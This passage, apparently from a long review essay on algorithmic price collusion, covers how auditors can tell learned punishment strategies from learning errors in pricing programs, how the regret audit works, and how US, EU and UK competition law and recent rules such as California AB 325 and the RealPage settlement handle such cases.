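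Researchers also disagree about the best-known case. Calvano and colleagues found that their programs earned little extra without memory. Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, replicated their market and reports that programs without memory still reach prices above the competitive level. Both findings can be true if the effect is small. An auditor should therefore compare how high prices are with and without memory. Otherwise, any price slightly above the competitive level would count as proof of an error.

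Lowering the programs' patience is a less reliable test. A threat works only on a seller that cares about future profits, so lower patience should bring prices down. But Xu and Zhao showed that patience also inflates the estimates of programs without memory, and this error also disappears when the programs become impatient. To tell the two apart, an auditor can lower patience in programs that have no memory. If their prices fall as well, patience was affecting prices in some way other than by supporting a threat.

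If profits rise as the market gets noisier, over-pruning is the likely cause, because noise weakens the other mechanisms. If profits fall, an auditor can't tell from that alone whether the programs lost a threat, stopped moving in step, or stopped drawing the same wrong conclusion from their price experiments.

All three changes require retraining the programs, so they test a design rather than the particular programs a firm is using. Two programs of the same design can end up at different prices for different reasons.

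### What a price war after a forced cut proves

The main advantage of the deviation test is that it works on programs that have already finished learning. But an unprofitable price cut does not prove punishment. In Frick's simulations, unprofitable cuts were more common early in training, when a cut could gain little profit, than after prices had risen.

A price war after a price cut does not show that the programs have learned to defend high prices in particular. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that a price *rise* also sets off a price war between Q-learners, although a cartel would have no obvious reason to punish a member for charging more. Some programs even settled at outcomes worse than the competitive benchmark and punished moves away from those. Epivent and Lambin acknowledge that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium,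 since a rule that punishes every departure from the usual price also punishes cuts.

Lambin goes further, arguing that the high prices and the price wars share a cause and that neither produces the other. While all the programs are experimenting, each one learns what its prices earn against rivals that often act at random. These estimates change slowly, though they can be far from what the same prices earn once the programs have settled down. If exploration fades for all the programs at the same time, they can overlook profitable deviations and stay at high prices. A forced price cut then moves them into situations where their old estimates happen to be higher for low prices. In Lambin's account, the resulting price war resembles punishment but isn't what keeps prices high.

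Calvano and colleagues had already answered a similar challenge, raised by the work of Asker and colleagues, in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021). They reaffirm that programs which explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. Their evidence is that price cuts fail in the deviation test and that profits drop when the programs give less weight to the future.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this evidence on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They trained each pair for two million periods and then switched learning off. The original result held up. When one program was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs both programs later returned to their earlier prices. When one program instead raised its price to the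 cartel level, the rival still cut its own price in 960 pairs.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a simple reason for the return to high prices. With learning turned off, each pair's next prices depend only on its last ones. There are 225 combinations of last prices, so every sequence must eventually repeat. In 914 pairs there was only one repeating pattern, which the programs reached from any starting point, so they would have returned to it after any disturbance. Even pairs with random numbers in their Q-tables returned 70 per cent of the time, although they took almost three times as long.

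This means that a return to the high price is not evidence of a threat, but it doesn't rule one out. Two sellers that both play win-stay, lose-shift also return to the high price from every starting point, and that strategy includes a real punishment. An auditor therefore needs to check whether deviating is profitable.

### Looking for the best deviation

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran two tests that gave different answers to this question. In the first, a forced one-period price cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, with an average gain of 0.035 in the first period and later losses of 0.208. In the second, they calculated the best possible plan against each rival's frozen program, accounting for all its reactions. Programs could have raised their discounted profit by an average of 17.5 per cent. Both programs were already doing as well as they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

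Under the payoffs in the table, a single cut can be unprofitable even when staying aggressive is profitable. Suppose the rival turns aggressive for one period after each undercut and is otherwise cautious, and the seller's own program returns to caution right after the forced cut. The seller then earns 3 and 0 instead of 2 and 2. At a discount factor of 0.95, the cut lowers its total payoff by 0.9, so the rival's threat passes the deviation test. But a seller that stayed aggressive would earn 3, 1, 3, 1 and so on, which is worth about 0.5 more in total than steady caution, so the punishment only works on a seller that responds to it badly.

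These results seem to conflict with the original experiment, in which the programs fell short of the attainable payoff by only about 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that figure as the loss from a single wrong step, measured only in situations that normally occur. Their own figure covers sustained departures from the usual prices. Training also explains part of the difference. When they trained five more pairs until the programs stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues had, the average gain from the best plan was 10.4 per cent.

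A gain of 10 or 17 per cent is too large to call the punishment complete, but the simple cut did lose money. These pairs had learned a response that deters one kind of deviation but had not learned that another kind is profitable. An auditor who had to label them either strategic or mistaken would lose this information. Reporting how much the best deviation would earn and how complicated it is would be more useful.

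### When a program punishes itself

A forced price cut can also lose money when the rival doesn't respond. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) let each of two Q-learners remember its own last price but not its rival's. Neither could react to the other, yet over 100 runs their prices ended closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one.

Courthoud then forced one program to undercut its rival, which kept its own price unchanged. The program cut its price further in the next period, then returned to its usual price. Its profit rose at first and then fell below normal, as it would have if the rival had retaliated.

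The mistake persists because the program rarely explores late in training, and almost never twice in a row. If it explores in 1 per cent of periods, the chance that it explores in two given consecutive periods is 1 in 10,000. A single experimental undercut is therefore nearly always followed by the program's own unprofitable reaction. This keeps its estimate of the value of undercutting low, and it never learns what would happen if it undercut and kept its price there.

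Courthoud points out that this fits Harrington's definition of collusion, because the program is rewarded for keeping to the high price and punished for leaving it. By the principle at the start of this section, however, it is an error, because the rival would not respond to a lasting price cut. Harrington also considered a rule for simple markets like this one that would forbid programs to base their prices on a rival's past prices. This example weakens the case for that rule, because these programs comply with it and still charge high prices.

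An auditor has to look at what the rival does as well as what the deviating program earns. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, prove that if a program's pattern of behaviour in a repeated game is the same after a rival's deviation as before it, the program cannot be carrying out a real punishment. A change in the pattern does not prove punishment, because a program can change its behaviour without making the deviation unprofitable.

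*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (October 2026) measures both the change in trading programs' behaviour and its cost. Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of neural-network agents, and each agent had to sell 100 units of an asset over ten periods. Selling lowers the price for both agents, so each gains by selling before the other, but together they do best by selling slowly. All ten pairs had lower trading costs than the competitive benchmark.

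Low costs alone would not show why the agents held back. Koulouris and Campajola first trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the usual selling schedule, to find a deviation that pays when nobody responds. They then forced one of the original agents to make the first trade of that deviation and compared its costs in three cases:

- Neither agent departs from its usual schedule.
- One agent deviates, and the other keeps to its usual schedule.
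- One agent deviates, and the other responds as it has learned to.

The difference between the first two cases is the gain from deviating. The difference between the last two is the loss from the other agent's response, so this loss would be zero if the deviating agent had only punished itself. In all ten pairs, the loss was larger than the gain, whichever agent deviated. The other agent sold more in periods 2 to 5, which lowered the price while the deviating agent still had units to sell. A second calculation confirmed that this change in timing was large enough to explain the loss.

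This is better evidence of a threat than low costs or a visible reaction would be. The agents had also kept exploring throughout training and had tried trades above and below the competitive amount, so a lack of exploration is a less likely explanation. But although the study reports 10,000 comparisons, the market had almost no noise and repeated tests of the same pair gave nearly identical results, so there were in effect only twenty comparisons, one for each of the two roles in ten pairs. Koulouris and Campajola also forced only the first trade, and did not test whether a longer plan would have been profitable, as it was against most of the Q-learners.

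### Retraining or replacing one agent

When a program can face only 225 situations, an auditor can calculate the best plan against it exactly. For larger programs, a learning algorithm can search for that plan. Courthoud proposes retraining a single program while the others stay frozen. The program starts exploring from scratch, and the auditor checks whether it ends up earning more than before.

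In Courthoud's simulations, the retrained program learned to exploit its rival and raised its own profit. It did so both in the original market, where the programs could see each other's past prices, and in a version where they could not. When the rival always charged the competitive price, retraining changed nothing because no better reply existed.

The test distinguishes competition from high prices that a better program could exploit. It does not distinguish an error from an incomplete threat, because the retrained program can earn more in either case. A complete threat would leave no extra profit to earn, so the most successful colluders would look competitive. The retrained program's behavior is more informative than its profit. It can undercut a stuck rival and keep its price there, but if the rival retaliates, it has to plan around the punishments.

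Firms are unlikely to agree to retrain their programs in a live market, because random prices cost money and every competitor would have to stop learning in the meantime. Courthoud therefore also tried a version that uses only one firm's records. If the firm's program explores, these records include what happened after it set unusual prices. Courthoud used the most recent example of each price in each situation to estimate what that price earned and what situation followed, then calculated the best plan from these estimates.

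The new plans set more competitive prices when the programs had been colluding, and did not improve on the existing strategy when the rival priced competitively. But they did not earn significantly more in the original market. Courthoud suspects they were fitted too closely to noise in the data, which is likely when each estimate rests on one observation. A firm whose program has stopped exploring would have even less useful data to give an auditor.

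An auditor can also give a program a new partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different training runs and let them continue learning, Δ fell from about 0.85 to about 0.2 before it partly recovered. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with learning switched off, and the average fell from 0.669 to 0.134 on a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the cartel price. The average fell just as far when the two programs had charged the same price with their old partners.

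They also matched each program with a scripted seller that kept its price high until somebody undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut this seller. Whatever the programs had learned about retaliation applied only to the partner they had trained with.

That does not make their behaviour an error, because people who cooperate also rely on conventions that a stranger would not know. Some errors also survive a change of partner. The two stuck sellers in the payoff table have no memory, so each would keep charging the high price with any new partner until it learned otherwise. Testing a program with a new partner shows whether the high prices depend on a particular pair, which is useful to know before replacing the program. But new agents can also learn the old behaviour, as the language-model experiments showed.

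### What an auditor can read in the program

Reading a program's source code may not let an auditor avoid experiments. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a review of research on learning algorithms, Hartline notes that a Q-learner's source code reveals no intent to collude even when the program has learned to keep prices high. The code describes how the program learns, while the program stores what it has learned as numerical values.

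The numbers in a small Q-table can help. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishing strategies by hand in tables of the same size as the learned ones. A chart of these strategies showed clean bands, with high prices above a threshold and low prices below it. The learned tables looked like random speckles except around the usual prices. The tables therefore had room for an orderly punishment, but training did not produce one. A disorderly punishment may still deter price cuts, and the loss from a simple price cut suggests that it sometimes did. An auditor can't make this comparison for a large neural network, because no one can read its behaviour from a list of situations.

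The reasons that language-model agents write down for their prices can match what the agents do next and still be wrong about the market. For example, the Gemini sellers that kept their price at 3.00 called it a stable equilibrium, although undercutting would have been more profitable. An auditor who took that explanation at face value would have mistaken an error for a strategy.

The text can also leave out the cause of a decision, as in the experiment where seven language models could not tell from an agent's reasoning that researchers had altered it. An agent that writes about avoiding a price war has stated an expectation, which its rivals may not fulfil. Such text can still help the auditor decide what to test. If the agents often mention retaliation, the auditor can force a price cut and see whether they retaliate.

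### The regret audit

The remaining test, from *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024), checks only whether a seller has responded well to the prices its rivals actually charged, not whether rivals would retaliate. If the seller has responded well, the test counts it as competitive. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) extends the test to sellers that never use some of the available prices.

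The audit uses a strict form of regret, called calibrated regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor checks whether another price would have earned more in the same periods, and adds up the missed profit. A weaker form compares the seller's profit with what one fixed price would have earned over all periods, and a colluding seller can pass it. In an example from the 2024 paper, a seller can recognise customers who will not pay much. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would earn more than this combination, so the seller passes the weaker test. But calibrated regret includes the extra profit the seller would have earned by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

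The seller has to record three things in every period: the price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability with which its program would have chosen each price. The auditor also needs a plausible range for the seller's costs, but not its source code or its rivals' prices. The calculation then has four steps:

1. **Estimate what each price would have sold.** The auditor divides the sales at the price charged by the probability of charging it, and enters zero for the other prices the program might have charged. If a program charges a low price one time in ten and sells 1 unit when it does, the auditor counts 10 units in that period and none in the other nine, which gives the correct average of 1. For a price the program would never have charged, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the data allow.
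2. **Calculate the regret.** For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement with the largest average gain and adds these gains together.
3. **Allow for unknown costs.** The auditor repeats the calculation for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest regret.
4. **Compare it with a limit.** The auditor adds a margin for chance errors. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice the regret that the regulator is willing to tolerate.

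The first step puts the burden of proof on the seller. A seller that never tries a lower price cannot show that the lower price would have earned less, so it may fail this step even if its price is competitive.

The audit also needs a great deal of data. In the version from 2025, the number of periods that guarantees a reliable result is

2 × ln(2*k*² ÷ *a*) × (*k* × *P* ÷ *r*)² × (1 ÷ *m* + 1)²

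where *k* is the number of prices, *P* the highest price, *r* the tolerated regret, *a* the accepted chance of a wrong result and *m* the smallest probability with which the program charges any price it uses. With ten prices up to 1, a tolerated regret of 0.05, a 5 per cent chance of error and a smallest probability of 1 per cent, this comes to nearly 7 billion periods. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent sales.

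### How an unknown cost hides high prices

The third step favors sellers and can benefit one that charges high prices. In the example where two sellers have no costs and fit a line to their sales, the cartel price is 2.083. If a seller had a unit cost of 0.83, this price would be its best response to a rival charging the same. An auditor who considers a cost of 0.83 plausible would therefore find no regret.

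Hartline and colleagues showed that this can happen with real learning programs. They simulated two Q-learners without memory, with optimistic initial estimates and unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Competition would have led to prices of 0.50 and 0.55, but in most of the 100 runs the programs settled at 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a regret limit of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its cost, but pass if the auditor thought the cost could be 0.3.

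These programs had no memory and could not threaten each other, so the audit would have missed a learning error in this case. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market and note that a regulator could require outside suppliers' software to record the costs sellers enter. That would help here because the programs were using the correct costs when they arrived at the high prices.

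### Why the audit treats errors and threats alike

Regret is calculated with the rivals' prices held fixed in each period, so it leaves out how they might have responded. In the payoff table, the low price always earns 1 more than the high price in the same period, so a seller that charges the high price in nine periods out of ten has a regret of 0.9 per period, whether or not its rival would have retaliated against the low price. A regulator cannot use the audit alone to distinguish an error from a strategy, and has to test how rivals respond as well.

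Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller that fails the audit may have optimised badly. They argue that it loses little by having to do better, because good algorithms are available and a firm that wants to maximise profit has no reason to use a bad one. Hartline adds that an auditor sometimes can't tell an error from a strategy by looking at behaviour. A seller may charge a high price because it expects others to follow, or because it doesn't know any better. If it never changes its price, the two cases look the same, and neither is competitive.

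This is an advantage for a regulator mainly concerned with what customers pay, because a stuck seller's customers pay as much as a colluding seller's. The audit also gives a usable result in mixed cases, such as the Q-learners whose punishment deterred a simple price cut but not a longer plan. Each seller can pass on its own, whatever its rivals do. In the example by Collina, Roth and colleagues, a well-behaved learner faced a seller that drew high prices at random. The learner would pass the audit and the other seller would fail.

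But regret measures a seller's missed profit, not harm to its customers. In the example with fitted lines, a seller that charges 1.15 while its rival charges the competitive price of 1.5625 is giving its customers a bargain, yet its regret is about 0.17, the same as that of a seller at the cartel price. An auditor can separate these cases using the second step of the audit, which identifies the price that would have earned more. If that price is lower than the one the seller charged, its customers have been paying too much.

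## Who is responsible when nobody intended the harm?

An audit may show that a seller's customers overpaid and that the seller would have earned more at a lower price. Who should be held responsible depends on what caused the harm, who could have foreseen it and who is legally liable. A firm may cause harm it could not have foreseen, or foresee harm for which it is not legally liable.

### Each firm gains from the other's mistake

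The two sellers that fit a demand line to their own sales show why blame is hard to divide. Both end up at the cartel price of 2.083 because each underestimates how many sales a higher price would cost it. Suppose instead that only seller A makes this mistake, while seller B responds correctly to A's price:

| | A charges | B charges | A earns | B earns | Customers overpay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
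| Neither is mistaken | 1.56 | 1.56 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 0 |
| Only A is mistaken | 1.97 | 1.64 | 2.34 | 2.71 | 0.62 |
| Both are mistaken | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 1.30 |

The last column is the amount by which each price exceeds the competitive price, multiplied by the units sold at it.

A's mistake lowers A's own profit by about 0.10 per period, whether or not B makes the same one, and raises B's profit by about 0.26. When both make it, both earn more only because each gains more from the other's mistake than it loses from its own. An inspector who examined only A's software would find that it lowers A's profit by about 4 per cent, which would look like a fault to raise with the vendor rather than evidence of a cartel.

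Each seller helped to cause the other's mistake. A would have found the right estimate if B's price had not moved together with A's. The table suggests that customers could blame each seller for half of the 1.30, but this leaves out B's part in A's mistake because the table takes A's wrong estimate as given.

The harm cannot be divided between the two stuck sellers in the original payoff table, because the high prices would end if either seller learned to undercut. Each owner can truthfully say that better software at the other firm would have prevented the harm.

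Under US antitrust law, each member of a price-fixing conspiracy is liable for all the damage the conspiracy caused. Without a conspiracy, that rule does not apply, and a court would have to decide how much of the harm each firm caused.

### Who could have foreseen it

The owner of a single shop cannot easily foresee a shared error. It may not know what software its rivals use, and its own records show healthy profits. A vendor that sells to several competitors knows much more. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, points out that a vendor designs pricing software to profit from selling it, rather than from using it as a firm that builds its own would. The vendor must therefore realise that its product will compete against itself. It also chooses the learning rate, the exploration schedule and the times at which prices change, and it can test two copies against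 each other before selling the software.

Researchers could foresee the problem too, but their warnings came late for many firms. Most of the experiments that isolate these errors date from 2021 or after, but German petrol stations could buy pricing software in 2017. So what a careful firm should have known depends on the year as well as the firm.

### What the law means by an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts now read this as requiring an agreement, which the Supreme Court has described as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". As Harrington explains in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, they also look for an overt act of communication between the firms. Because the law forbids the process of agreeing, a high price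 is legal in itself, and so is a pattern of rewards and punishments that keeps it high, if the firms arrived at it by watching each other's prices.

The judges who drew this line still thought tacit collusion was harmful. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote that it was undesirable but that courts could hardly remedy it, since they cannot order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react when it sets prices. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that the assumptions behind this tolerance do not hold for algorithms, and that existing antitrust law can cover tacit collusion between them.

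Sethi's argument works better for learned threats than for learning errors. Programs that punish price cuts do what tacitly colluding managers do, so a court could try to extend the concept of agreement to them. Two stuck programs do not respond to each other's price cuts, so a court would find no common scheme. But Breyer's practical objection is weaker for stuck programs, because a court could order a firm to test lower prices without telling it to ignore its competitors' reactions.

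Harrington considers whether the programs themselves could have the required understanding. A company is liable for what its employees agree to, even when they act against its instructions, so perhaps it should be liable for its software too. He doubts that a court would accept this, and cites the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer can follow rules for handling symbols without understanding any of them. Even a program that understood its own prices would need to know that its rival understood the arrangement. Some antitrust lawyers argue instead that programmers can build in compliance and so have no excuse. Harrington replies that complying with the Sherman Act only means not communicating unlawfully, and the programs already meet that requirement.

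European law seems broader at first. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and also "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. According to Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues in *By Fair Means or Foul*, the European Court of Justice requires a concerted practice to involve a minimum degree of coordination, market conduct that follows from it, and a causal link between the two. The coordination need not be binding. Reducing the normal uncertainty about what competitors will do is enough, but the firms must have had at least indirect contact. Each firm remains free to adapt to what it observes or expects of the others.

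Schlechtinger and colleagues simulated markets with three or five sellers whose prices were set by neural networks. In half of the comparable settings, each program could observe only its own price and costs. Prices still rose well above the competitive level, much as they did when the programs could see everyone's prices. A program's profit depends on its rivals' prices, so it learns something about them without any contact, and the law allows every firm to draw conclusions from its own profit. Schlechtinger and colleagues conclude that without detectable coordination, the outcome is legally neutral under current doctrine, though they think this is debatable for algorithms. Their experiment did not include a deviation test, so it is unclear whether the high prices came from a learned threat or a learning error. The difference doesn't matter under Article 101, because neither involves contact.

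Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, likewise sees a gap in Article 101 where firms unwittingly allow self-learning programs to coordinate. The gap arises for a stuck learner because there is no unlawful act, not because it is unclear whose act the price is. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors state that an algorithm remains under the control of the firm that uses it, so the firm is liable for any unlawful pricing the algorithm carries out. British law prohibits agreements and concerted practices in nearly the same words, and has the same gap.

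### When competitors share software

Shared software can supply the contact between competitors that independent learners lack. In 2016, the European Court of Justice ruled on a message sent through the Lithuanian travel booking system Eturas that announced a cap on travel agencies' discounts. The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless it distanced itself from the practice. Having an account on the system was not enough by itself to justify that presumption.

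In a 2023 version of their trading study, Dou and colleagues describe the shared learning bias as relying on a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier. This is a reasonable description of the economics, because the bias is profitable only while the speculators use similarly flawed programs. But it is too strong as a legal claim, because the competitors must also have some understanding with one another, and traders who happen to build on the same model have none. In August 2025 a US appeals court rejected a claim by Las Vegas hotel guests on related grounds. It held that hotels did not restrain competition merely by each licensing the same pricing software, where the guests did not allege that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

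If direct evidence of an agreement is missing, a court can consider circumstantial evidence. Harrington proposes a test for whether competitors coordinated their decisions to adopt a vendor's software. If they did, the vendor would design the software to raise prices for the group. Adopters would then charge more than other firms, and their prices would rise with the number of adopters. If each firm adopted the software independently, Harrington's model predicts that adopters' average price would equal other firms' average price and would not depend on the number of adopters.

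A shared error could make this test give the wrong answer. Suppose the mistake in the table at the start of this section comes with the vendor's software. A single adopter then charges 1.97 while its rival charges 1.64, and two adopters charge 2.08 each. These prices show both signs of coordinated adoption, though nobody coordinated. Harrington's prediction for independent adopters assumes that the vendor designed the software correctly for its purpose. Before relying on the test, a court would need to rule out faulty software as the cause.

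### What the current rules cover

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, makes it unlawful to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The definition, as quoted by Mondaq, requires that two or more persons use the method and that it "uses competitor data" to influence a price. It therefore does not cover a seller that wrote its own program, or two sellers whose identical programs each use only that seller's own sales data. A common program that includes rivals' prices meets the definition, even though including them corrects the error in the fitted demand line. Its users would still be liable only if they conspired.

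The law firm A&O Shearman, in *California trains its sights on algorithmic collusion*, notes that some lawyers think this part of the bill mostly restates existing law, and says the new element is a ban on coercing others through such software. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* criticises the bill for targeting only explicit collusion through shared tools. But the bill could still affect independent learners because it also lowers the standard a complaint must meet, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. Customers who see only that two sellers' prices are high and move together may find it easier to start a lawsuit, even if they lose once the evidence shows the sellers had no agreement.

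New York's law applies to rented homes. The law firm Davis Polk points out that, like California's, it depends on whether software uses competitors' data. It covers landlords who, knowingly or with reckless disregard, use software that collects and processes information from several landlords and recommends rents or other lease terms. It does not cover a landlord whose program learns only from that landlord's own buildings.

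The largest American dispute over pricing software also concerns shared data. RealPage supplies software that recommends rents, and the federal government alleged that it used confidential information from competing landlords to do so. Under a settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would:

- stop using competitors' nonpublic data when its software recommends rents;
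- train its models only on nonpublic data at least 12 months old, and on none from active leases;
- remove or redesign features that limit price cuts or align competitors' prices;
- accept a court-appointed monitor.

The cases are at different stages. A judge has entered a final judgment against the landlord LivCor (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026). The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for another landlord, Willow Bridge, dated July, refers to the RealPage judgment as not yet entered. Several states have told the court that the federal deal with RealPage does not end their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In a separate lawsuit by renters, a court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M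 to renters*, 2026).

None of these terms would prevent a learning error. The Willow Bridge proposal lets the company use its own pricing software as long as the software does not draw on other companies' nonpublic data or pool data from buildings with different owners. The software may use public data, such as advertised rents, but does not have to. A landlord could therefore comply while fitting a line to its own rents and vacancies, the method that raised rents in the simulated Boston market. The ban on features that limit price cuts would help if such a feature kept rents high, but not if the software had learned the wrong demand curve.

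British and European authorities have also focused on common suppliers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warned in a 2018 working paper, which Harrington quotes, that prices could rise if enough of an industry used the same algorithm. That concern covers price rises caused by a shared error, but the prohibition the CMA would have to enforce still requires an agreement or a concerted practice.

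### Trading programs and market manipulation

Besides cartel law, trading firms are subject to laws against market manipulation, which do not always require an agreement. US securities law prohibits trades that move a price and are meant to induce others to buy or sell. It also prohibits deceptive schemes if the trader acted intentionally or, in most courts, recklessly. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation relies more on effects. It covers trades that give misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level, and its basic definition does not mention intent.

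The over-pruning speculators would be hard to prosecute under either law. Their orders are real and in the right direction but too small, and a trader generally has no duty to act on its information. A prosecutor in Europe might argue that the resulting price is artificial, but the speculators' orders push it towards the asset's true value.

Dou and colleagues later studied planning programs that learned to create bubbles and profit from trend-followers, which is much closer to manipulation. Under the EU definition, a regulator could rely on the trades' effect on the price. An American prosecutor would have to show a purpose, but the firm may have told its program only to earn as much as possible. Like cartel law, manipulation law therefore covers the learned strategy better than the learning error.

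### Banning certain pricing rules

The remaining proposals would change the law. One way to compare them is to apply each to a firm whose software tests prices for a month, settles on a high price and never tests again.

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington proposes to ban pricing algorithms that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones, whether or not the firms have agreed on anything. Investigators would read the program, or feed it different market conditions and record how its prices respond. Firms could run the same check themselves, so they would know in advance whether they were breaking the law.

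Harrington judges a ban by its likelihood ratio:

probability of banning a collusive program ÷ probability of banning a competitive program

If a ban caught 60 per cent of collusive programs and 5 per cent of competitive ones, the ratio would be 12. To find suitable bans, he suggests that researchers first let learning programs produce both high and competitive prices in simulated markets. They would then look for properties that the programs have only when prices are high, and finally rerun the simulations with those properties forbidden.

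The firm that stopped testing would pass a ban on punishment, because its program charges the same price whatever its rival does and so neither rewards nor punishes it. Harrington intends this result, since his proposal allows a program to charge any price, high or low. The ban would not protect against errors, because it would catch stuck programs no more often than competitive ones.

Harrington's three steps might still be useful if researchers applied them to how programs learn. They could find that programs in high-price markets had explored too little, and Harrington observes that price experiments tend to make coordination harder. But his ban applies to the pricing rule a program has learned. A competitive firm with higher costs could also always charge 2.083, so it would not make sense to ban that rule.

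He suggests Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act as a legal basis. It prohibits unfair methods of competition and does not require an agreement. A threat against price-cutters is easier to call an unfair method than a failure to experiment, which loses the firm money and benefits its rivals.

### Liability for a foreseeable design

A second approach would make firms pay for harm that a reasonable designer could have foreseen and prevented. American courts often judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the size of that harm. In the example with fitted lines, random price changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 cost each seller 0.01 per period, or 0.02 for both. If both sellers make the mistake, customers overpay 1.30 per period. If continuing the random changes reliably prevented the mistake, they would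 be worth their cost whenever its probability was above about 1.5 per cent.

By this standard, the firm that stopped testing after a month was careless if it could have known the risk. A vendor that sells to competitors probably could have known, but a small shop that kept the default settings probably could not. The standard puts the burden on whoever can best prevent the harm, and it applies to errors as well as threats.

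Holding firms liable for careless design would need new legislation in most places. Firms have no general duty to charge their customers a competitive price, so a firm that designs its pricing software carelessly breaches no such duty. Customers would also have to prove what better software would have charged, which depends on how the rival's software would have responded. Marty and Warin (2023), in *Deciphering Algorithmic Collusion*, suggest shifting the burden of proof to firms that use pricing algorithms. This would help customers, because the firm holds the settings and test results. But a firm can only account for its own program, and its competitor's program may be part of the cause.

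### Rules based on outcomes

A third approach is to test pricing programs regardless of how the price came about. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) recommend statistical tests on the data that programs produce in use, with legal protection for programs that pass. They also recommend closer scrutiny of vendors that competitors share and of software that combines competitors' sensitive data.

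Hartline and colleagues prove that good learners cannot avoid picking up useful information from one another. A simplified version of the proof has 100 rounds. In the first 50, one action earns 0.5 per round and another loses 1. In the last 50, the first action loses 1 per round and the second earns 1. A third action always earns 0. No single action earns more than 0 in total, but a program that meets the strict regret standard must switch from the first action to the second in time to earn at least 25. Its choices therefore contain valuable information about its surroundings. The same happens in some games where the surroundings are another program that learns gradually. A law that forbade all implicit exchange of information would therefore forbid this kind of learning.

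The proof is a good argument against requiring programs to be completely independent. It is a weaker argument against the laws in California and New York, which Hartline and colleagues also criticize as bans on algorithms. Those laws restrict the use of competitors' data in shared software, and a program that learns from its owner's profits does not need that data.

The firm that stopped testing would fail an outcome test like the regret audit, even if its price were competitive. Outcome rules are therefore the surest way to catch a learning error, but they put innocent firms under suspicion for lacking data. They are also the furthest from existing law. American antitrust law does not prohibit high prices, and the EU's rule against unfair prices applies only to dominant firms, which two evenly matched competitors usually are not.

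### When ignorance becomes a choice

The owner of a faulty program may come to understand why it is so profitable. Its position could change in four stages:

1. The owner has no idea that a lower price would earn more.
2. The owner suspects it and tells the staff not to test lower prices.
3. The owner knows it, but expects that a price cut would soon teach the rival's program to cut prices too, and so leaves the program alone.
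4. The owner and the rival assure each other, directly or through their vendor, that neither will change its software.

Customers pay the same price at every stage. At the third, the owner intends the high price, although the program is still making an error. But under Section 1 the conduct becomes unlawful only at the fourth stage, when the firms communicate. Judge Richard Posner has written that a firm may raise its price while counting on its competitors to do the same, as long as the firms have not communicated about it. A firm that counts on its competitor's ignorance is legally no worse off.

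The doctrine of wilful blindness does not close this gap. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the US Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The owner at the second stage fits that description. But the doctrine replaces only proof of knowledge, and Section 1 also requires an agreement. Wilful blindness would matter more under a law on careless design, or under one like New York's that covers reckless disregard, if its other conditions were met.

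Such laws would also need a way to tell the second and third stages from the first. In Harrington's opening example, managers independently adopt learning programs and keep them because profits rise. He rightly treats the managers as innocent, since every firm keeps software that seems to work. Better evidence of intent would be an internal test in which a lower price earned more, followed by an instruction to stop testing. An owner might have a legitimate reason to ignore one result, such as a noisy sample or a planned change of product, but would find it harder to explain forbidding a repeat of the test.

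## Which remedies work against errors, and which only against strategy?

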